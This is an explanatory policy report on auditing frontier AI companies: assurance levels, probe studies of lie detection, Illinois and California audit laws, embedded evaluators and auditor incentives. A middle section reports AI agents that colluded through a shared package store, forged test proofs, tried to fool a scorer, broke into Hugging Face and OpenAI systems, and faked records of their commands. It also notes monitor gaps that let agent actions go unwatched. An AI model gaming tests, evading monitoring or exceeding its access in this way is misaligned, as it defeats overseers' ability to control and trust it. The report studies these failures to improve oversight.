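- theft of models or data, and tampering with them
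- social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead the public about the company's risks. Fernhill might use a more capable model internally with fewer safeguards, or relax a filter after the audit ends. It might protect its public service well but store the model's parameters carelessly, and anyone who stole them could run the model without filters. Auditors would therefore also examine how the company uses its computing hardware and who makes its safety decisions. Their findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held.

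The paper sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, word probabilities, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that only skilled testers can bring out; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment |
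| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Careless practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
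| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

An auditor at level 1, who largely accepts what the company says, could easily miss Fernhill's February retraining. At level 2 the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model under audit was the one on sale, and so would probably find the drop to 88 per cent. If Fernhill had secretly trained another large model, finding it would probably take a level 3 audit, in which auditors track how the company uses its computing power.

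Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Even $4 million is only 0.1 per cent of Fernhill's $4 billion revenue, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company of that size.

Feasibility is a bigger problem. The paper considered level 1 achievable in January 2026 and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. It said level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 4 is meant for cases such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, so the treaty that Jeffrey Sachs proposes might depend on methods that don't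 yet exist.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. They usually tested a model once, paid little attention to how the company managed risk, and often published few details of their methods. Brundage and colleagues could name only a few early examples of deeper evaluations, including the non-profit METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

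Outside evaluators had better access at OpenAI by the summer. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The two researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review was closer to level 2 in depth, but it lasted three weeks instead of months and covered one system instead of the whole company.

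### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more data and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how far into a model each probe could see, how many responses it received and how many parameters the probe had. They ran each combination 64 times.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
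|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor asks | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Did the developer pass off an answer to some other input? | Did the model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then six hidden layers |
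| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The hidden layers are the stages between a model's input and its output. Probing started at the layer nearest the output and moved back towards the input.

The best result that probes can achieve depends on the auditor's data, computing power and level of access to the model. If probes do as well with little access and plenty of data as with deep access and little data, the auditor can substitute one for the other. If more data doesn't improve the best result, it can't make up for a lack of access.

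The fairness gap is the difference between a model's approval rates for two groups. If it approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained each classifier on invented data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones, and then checked the probes' estimates against the true gaps. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

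This makes sense because the gap is a difference between the model's average outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs. An auditor checking whether Fernhill 4 underrates some patients' pain may therefore need many test cases more than a look inside the model.

In the manipulated-responses task, a dishonest developer answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a similar input that reversed the model's prediction but still looked plausible. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

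Probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With all of these, the average reached about 0.69, still far from reliable. Extra data helped probes that had more than the prediction, up to about 100 queries per model. An auditor who suspects that a company is swapping its answers would have good reason to insist on deeper access.

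**Lies.** The language models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers took these transcripts from an existing collection, Liars' Bench, and hid the instructions from the probes.

Access to one hidden layer raised a probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. On average, extra data made up for most of the missing access but not all of it. At 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

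Results also differed across the four models. Using the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, although more data could substitute for access to Mistral's hidden layers. A law that set auditors' access based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, such as a model falsely claiming ignorance after the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the scores were 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training transcripts usually made these results slightly worse. This is a serious problem for real auditors, who can't train a probe on lies that nobody has caught yet.

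The exact numbers are a poor guide to frontier audits. The classifiers had only five inputs, and even the largest language model was far smaller than Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion parameters. The researchers knew the right answers in advance and could use every level of access, because they had trained the classifiers themselves and the language models were open-weight. Their plots show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look more accurate than they are. However, a better method might achieve more with the same resources, and the study didn't test access to parameters, training data or company records.

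The broader finding, that the most useful resource depends on the audit question, is more likely to carry over. Legislators could require the access, data and computing power each question needs instead of the same kind of access for every audit. If a company had good reason to keep its model's internals private, an auditor could sometimes ask for more queries and computing power instead.

### Six days inside OpenAI

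The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested what outsiders can learn about a real failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the AI agents involved behaved. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The task was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

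The agents were meant to work in isolation, but some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the proof. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and fail them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. On 11 July, hundreds of them entered Hugging Face's systems as part of that search, and about 700 took part in the attack overall. Most of the activity had stopped by 13 July, when Hugging Face blocked what remained. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

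Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this, because the law defines a critical incident narrowly. OpenAI nevertheless invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

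METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigators couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

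The agreement excluded some of the most important questions, including how far the intrusion went, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would work. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks that break-in is probably a better indication of how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR had described a fuller inquiry that would trace the behaviour back to a model's training and assess whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

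Extra time made a clear difference even to the seven questions. OpenAI first invited the team for two days, then twice asked it back to deal with gaps in the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the Indian Express that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days. She said the team learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, their published account would have been much less accurate.

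They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. METR says these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of those they were studying. It didn't catch them lying but isn't confident that it would have.

The investigators still reconstructed how the collaboration began and grew, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked records of commands, all of them small trials. To check whether OpenAI had given them enough data, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They judged that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity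 on the main message board.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This finding is somewhat reassuring, but it depends partly on the AI readers, which METR feared might be too charitable.

Kevin Frazier, who heads work on AI and law at the University of Texas, is more pessimistic in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). He says the public still doesn't know how deeply the agents got into OpenAI's systems, and worries that only people with access to chips or computing credits can hold the companies to account. The investigators needed credits from OpenAI to read so many transcripts, and OpenAI had to raise their usage limits twice. A law that gave auditors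 access to records but no computing power might leave them with more evidence than they could read.

### What auditors can check without proving safety

Krywko writes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit and that models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Qualified people are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't check work that none of its members understands. These are strong reasons to distrust any certification that a frontier model is safe.

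They are weaker reasons to reject audits, because many useful checks concern the company. An auditor can find out whether an engineer's warning reached the person who approved Fernhill's release, and whether the company kept its logs after an incident and told the victims. These checks require records, interviews and time, but no general theory of how models behave. Progress in AI could still make them harder. The agents in the Hugging Face case faked some of their own records, so future auditors may need logs that the agents under investigation can't access.

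In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also report that government testers in Britain and the United States found problems that developers corrected before release. These findings gave the companies specific faults to fix, but they did not prove that any model was safe.

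METR and Redwood have not verified OpenAI's repairs to the monitoring system, and the Hugging Face investigation excluded its planned remedies. Yet checking whether a company has fixed a known fault is usually easier than finding an unknown one. Legislators who want a modest but useful audit rule could start by requiring auditors to return and check whether the company has fixed the faults they found.

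Even a thorough audit of this kind could approve a company that followed every procedure but still released a model with a danger nobody had thought to test for. Auditors should therefore report exactly what they checked, for how long and with what access. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a three-week, black-box evaluation that "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A customer reading this would know that the auditors looked for one kind of danger and had three weeks to do so.

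## Who would audit, who would pay, and who would decide what is published?

Even a precise audit report is of little use if the company can choose a lenient auditor or redact the embarrassing parts. Illinois now requires audits but has few rules for auditors. California does regulate auditors, though companies there don't have to be audited. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. Under each of these arrangements, the company chooses the outsider and usually pays them.

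### Illinois: compulsory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's audit duty as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. According to the General Assembly's engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty begins on 1 January 2028. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group earned over $500 million in the previous year. If a developer passes those thresholds later, the duty applies after 90 days.

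The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework and met its other duties on safety frameworks and disclosure. An audit firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. But no official checks any of this in advance. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, point out in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors.

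Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits or a joint research project would count. The Act requires auditors to disclose their staff's other conflicts of interest but doesn't forbid such conflicts.

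Suppose Fernhill's auditor discovers the February retraining. The auditor would have to describe it in the report as a material deviation, explain it and recommend improvements. Within 30 days Fernhill would have to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Fernhill writes the summary and may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It might remove the 88 per cent figure, for example, on the grounds that attackers could use it.

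The officials also receive the redacted copy, and Fernhill may keep its redactions even if they ask to see the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected that they might hold one, but the audit provisions give them no clear right to demand it. The auditor has seen everything, but Fernhill can bind the auditor to confidentiality and restrict note-taking and copying. An honest auditor could therefore find a serious fault without the attorney general ever reading about it.

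The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately deep audit at $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved in fees. Bad publicity and lost customers probably deter companies more than the fines do.

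### California: regulated auditors, voluntary audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit from 2029 to register first with California's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

Registration is mostly a matter of disclosure. An auditor supplies its name, certifications and working methods, and the agency publishes them with a notice that the state does not endorse the firm. The rules of conduct are stricter than in Illinois:

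- An auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee is acceptable.
- It may not audit systems or controls that it helped to design or run.
- It may not assign people who worked on the subject of the audit as the company's employees in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

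Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from joining a company they had audited within 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this ban, so Fernhill's lead auditor could sign a favourable report and start work at Fernhill the next day. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

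SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the result. They must also be independent of the company in their operations and management. Each year they must tell the agency and the legislature about changes in their funding that affect their independence.

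SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to hire anyone or undergo an audit, so Fernhill could operate in California for years without hiring a registered auditor. If it did commission an audit, AB 1405 would require the auditor to give Fernhill the report, with a description of anything the auditor couldn't examine, but neither law makes Fernhill publish it.

The laws still matter for the Illinois audits because a developer could offer a Californian designation as evidence that its auditor is competent. California could also require audits later without first having to establish a pool of auditors.

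Lawsuits provide another incentive. The first version of SB 813 to address them would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an approved private body had certified its model. A later version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final text, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit. Lawyers writing for Mondaq think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But a victim could use an audit to show that the company knew about a fault and did not fix it. A cautious company might therefore avoid a voluntary audit.

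On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. It must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to go further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the options include placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and having them check the safety documents companies already file. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

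### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit requirement. They also endorsed both Californian bills, though OpenAI did so only after changing its position shortly before Newsom signed them, according to an Axios report in Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Neither Californian bill requires an audit, so they place little burden on the companies.

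*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists who supported the bill in July. The non-profit Fathom sponsored it. The Alliance for Secure AI supported it because there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. Oakland Privacy, the Omidyar Network and the Transparency Coalition were also in favour, while the youth-led group Encode wanted the legislature to help appoint the commission that the bill then proposed.

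TechNet opposed the bill, arguing that Ohio and Connecticut were developing different schemes and that developers could face incompatible definitions of good practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or would in effect be regulation.

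Legislators removed the commission from the final law, along with its power to write safety standards. The agency will instead consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This answers the Chamber's main objection, but it leaves applicants to propose their own benchmarks and methods, so Fernhill may be able to choose the verification organisation with the easiest test.

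AB 1405 had similar supporters and opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, lists Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition in favour, and industry associations including TechCA against. Shea Brown, the founder of the audit firm BABL AI, testified for the bill, which would regulate his firm but also give it an official credential.

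In their opposition letter, TechCA, TechNet, the California Chamber and CCIA called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed professional standards, independence and penalties for misconduct. The registry supplies some of these, so the groups will find it harder to argue that audits must wait because nobody regulates the auditors. The Assembly committee thought the lack of a framework for auditors helped explain why California had never enacted an AI audit requirement. By July 2026, legislators had removed audit requirements from at least four bills, on frontier models, health care and chatbots.

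### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI matched the pledge within days and promised assessors "editorial independence", but neither company's promise is legally binding.

In October Reuters reported that both companies had then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Both companies disputed parts of this account.

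- Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them.
- OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

The anonymous accounts are difficult to check, but Anthropic's answer partly confirms them. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, whatever the reason for it. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

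The companies have secrets to protect, since an evaluator who learns how Anthropic trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. But the same information may help auditors judge how dangerous a model is. If Fernhill retrained version 4 in a way that weakened its refusals, the training method would be both a trade secret and the cause of the fault.

Two of the protections under discussion would create new problems. Having company employees watch the evaluators at work might make an engineer hesitate to mention the retraining, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. Barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on one client, and nobody could compare two companies' safeguards first-hand.

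Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to business customers and train about 30,000 Accenture employees. Faculty's parent therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though that doesn't show that Faculty would soften a finding. California's rule against business ties that impair independence might exclude such an auditor, but the Illinois ban might not unless a court reads "financial interest" broadly.

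More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have argued in a public letter that evaluators should, at a minimum, control their findings, have broad access to the companies and be safe from retaliation.

| | Illinois | California | Embedded evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | Yes, from 2028, if it is large enough | No | No, but OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to |
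| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer | The developer, from registered auditors | The developer |
| Who receives the full findings? | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract |
| What must the public see? | The developer's summary and a redacted report | Nothing | Nothing by law; the companies promise key findings |
| What happens to a bad auditor? | Nothing specified | Removal from the register, and possible referral to the attorney general | The developer can end the contract |

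### The supply of auditors

The four largest accounting firms employ about 1.5 million people worldwide, while METR had a few dozen employees in 2025. METR's largest announced grant, from the philanthropic Audacious Project in 2024, was about $17 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has received about £66 million a year.

According to the Malackowskis, accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written standard, which is what Illinois requires, but have yet to build knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Evaluation groups have that knowledge, but they test models instead of certifying compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. A research relationship need not involve a financial interest, so the Malackowskis overstate the case when they write that Illinois forbids exactly this arrangement.

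The number of audits required is also small. Fatima Faisal Khan counted roughly five frontier developers, so Illinois might need about five reports a year. A federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require two audits a year of each large developer, or about ten in total. The Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of models every four months, or about 15 a year. A few good teams could do this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

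The main shortage is of people who understand both frontier models and auditing, and AI companies can pay them more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report urging California to strengthen its evaluation sector, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. Another writer now works for California's emergency services office, so governments can recruit such experts too.

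Joint teams are the obvious short-term answer. An accounting firm could check Fernhill's records and approvals while an evaluation group repeated Fernhill's tests. Illinois already allows this, because an auditor can show its competence by contracting with technical experts.

Anthropic plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years on independent assessment. That averages at least $200 million a year, about 50 times the cost of even a $4 million audit, so a lack of money is probably not the main obstacle. The difficulty is that one audited company would then supply a large part of the field's income.

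### When the audited company chooses and pays

Suppose Fernhill pays Calder, an invented audit firm, $1 million a year, and Calder hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If Calder finds the February retraining, and reporting it honestly makes Fernhill 50 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, Calder loses an expected $2.5 million in fees. The Illinois rule against conditional fees protects this year's fee, but it doesn't remove this pressure because Fernhill can still hire another auditor next year.

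If softening the report would also cost Calder $20 million in other business were it exposed, Calder makes more money by reporting honestly when the chance of exposure is above 12.5 per cent. Below that, it makes more by describing the retraining as a minor departure from procedure. Many auditors would still be honest, but a law shouldn't depend on their honesty.

Bruce Barcott, in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), argues that audit firms risk their reputations, and that one case of fraud can destroy a firm, as it destroyed Arthur Andersen. But Andersen faced that risk and still failed in its audits of Enron. The risk deters an auditor only if someone is likely to discover the failure. In Illinois, officials see a redacted report and have no programme for inspecting auditors. California's agency may investigate after a complaint,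 but few people outside the company will know enough to complain, as with New York City's hiring algorithms.

### Changing who chooses, who pays and who edits

If a regulator chose the auditor, Fernhill couldn't punish Calder by replacing it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those chosen by plants to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

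This experiment is the best evidence that the usual arrangement distorts audits and that governments can correct it. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much assignment alone achieved. Model evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements, which a second technician can repeat, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about a model. The findings therefore apply best to checks of records, dates and repeatable tests, such as checking whether Fernhill tested the February version.

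Officials who assign auditors could send a hostile one to a company they dislike. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would reduce that risk. Under the federal draft, according to the Assembly committee, a federal centre would license the auditors, receive their results and discipline them, but developers would still hire them.

**A pooled levy.** Each covered developer could instead pay into a common fund. If five developers each had two $1 million audits a year, the total cost would be $10 million. Split equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.05 per cent of Fernhill's revenue. The fund could also train new auditors, which no single client has much reason to pay for. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would be "financially independent of any given developer". In American financial auditing, a levy on listed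 companies helps pay for the board that inspects auditors, although the companies still hire the auditors.

A levy achieves little if Fernhill still chooses its auditor, because Calder would be just as anxious to keep the contract if a fund paid it. Under pooled payment, someone other than the company needs to assign the auditor, or the auditor needs at least a fixed term during which the company can't dismiss it.

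European law generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, though countries may allow longer. American law requires the lead partner to change after five years but lets the firm stay. Compulsory rotation of firms would limit how much future business Calder could lose by reporting honestly, and the next auditor might notice what Calder had missed.

Rotating auditors suits AI less well while there are few of them and they need time to understand a company. The Hugging Face investigators changed their view considerably over six days, and a new team would have had to start again. If Anthropic's publication policy lets it approve reports by new evaluators but not by established ones, frequent rotation would also keep replacing evaluators who can publish freely with ones who need its approval. Rotating team leaders would preserve more knowledge than rotating firms.

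**Reporting redactions.** None of these changes would stop Fernhill from deleting the 88 per cent figure. Illinois makes the company explain its own redactions, but the company has a reason to make them sound routine. Anthropic's framework has a better rule, which is that the evaluator publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they matter. Calder could then write that Fernhill had removed a test result that affected Calder's conclusion, without revealing the number.

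Readers would still not know the redacted number, so legislators could also give the attorney general the unredacted report. Officials could then challenge the reasons given for redactions, which the public has to take on trust. This would be easier to introduce than assignment or a levy because it needs no new auditors or fund, but it would require officials who can understand the report and keep it confidential.

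Redaction rules also can't restore what an evaluator chose to leave out. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood acknowledge that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced some of their decisions when drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. An evaluator with a legal right to return the next year would have less reason for such caution.

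## Which developers, models and harms should the rules cover?

A law that requires AI audits has to specify which companies need them. Legislators can base this on the computing power used to train a model, a company's revenue or research spending, what the model can do, or how people use it. They also have to decide whether the duties start before a model is released and which harms the rules cover.

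### Computing power, money, capability and use

American legislators usually start with computing power when deciding which models to cover. A developer can estimate how much a model will use before training begins, and officials can check the estimate against hardware records. CSIS traces the usual American threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. But the amount of computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

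The state laws add a revenue test so that only wealthy companies carry the heavier duties. Anthropic also wants to spare start-ups and smaller developers whose models pose little risk of catastrophe. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that in July 2025 the company suggested covering developers with revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Anthropic's June 2026 framework raises the revenue threshold to $500 million and counts only revenue from AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says this would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

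Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on spending, which can cover a company before it sells anything. Demis Hassabis would use benchmark scores, as the White House's voluntary framework does for cyber skills. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar also define superintelligence by what it can do. Their criteria include speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Capability tests are the most closely tied to the danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and a developer that tests carelessly may never learn that the rule applies to it.

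In 2023, IBM preferred rules based on how a model is used. Such rules would cover a small model that rejects job applicants but not a huge one that writes poems. They suit harms that depend on where a model is used, but they would not cover a model that escaped during testing, before it had any customers.

### The thresholds

| Rule | Computing power used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: basic duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | No test |
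| The same states: full duties | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
| EU: basic duties | About 10²³, as a guide | No test |
| EU: systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the AI Office | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: basic duties | More than 10²⁶ | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: large developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
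| FRONTIER Act: very large developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

California's law gives every frontier developer some duties, such as reporting critical incidents, and gives large ones more, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. CSIS incorrectly describes the law as covering only developers above the $500 million revenue line. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed, has three tiers. A federal draft in June had used the states' $500 million line, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

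### Four invented developers

Fernhill is the large laboratory. Quillon is a new entrant with rich investors and hardly any customers. Harrow is a hospital group that adapts someone else's open-weight model to its own records. Wexcombe is a private university with a teaching hospital, and its researchers trained a model on donated computing time.

| | Training operations | Revenue | AI spending |
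|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4 billion last year, $7 billion over three years | $5 billion last year, $12 billion over three years |
| Quillon | 2 × 10²⁶ | $10 million over three years | $1.8 billion last year, $3 billion over three years |
| Harrow | 10²³, on top of a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion a year, none from AI | $30 million a year |
| Wexcombe | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion a year, none from AI | $40 million a year |

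The rules treat them very differently.

| Rule | Fernhill | Quillon | Harrow | Wexcombe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Full duties | Basic duties | Escapes | Full duties |
| New York | Full duties | Basic duties | Escapes | Exempt |
| Illinois | Full duties, including the audit | Basic duties | Unclear | Full duties, on the wording of the definitions |
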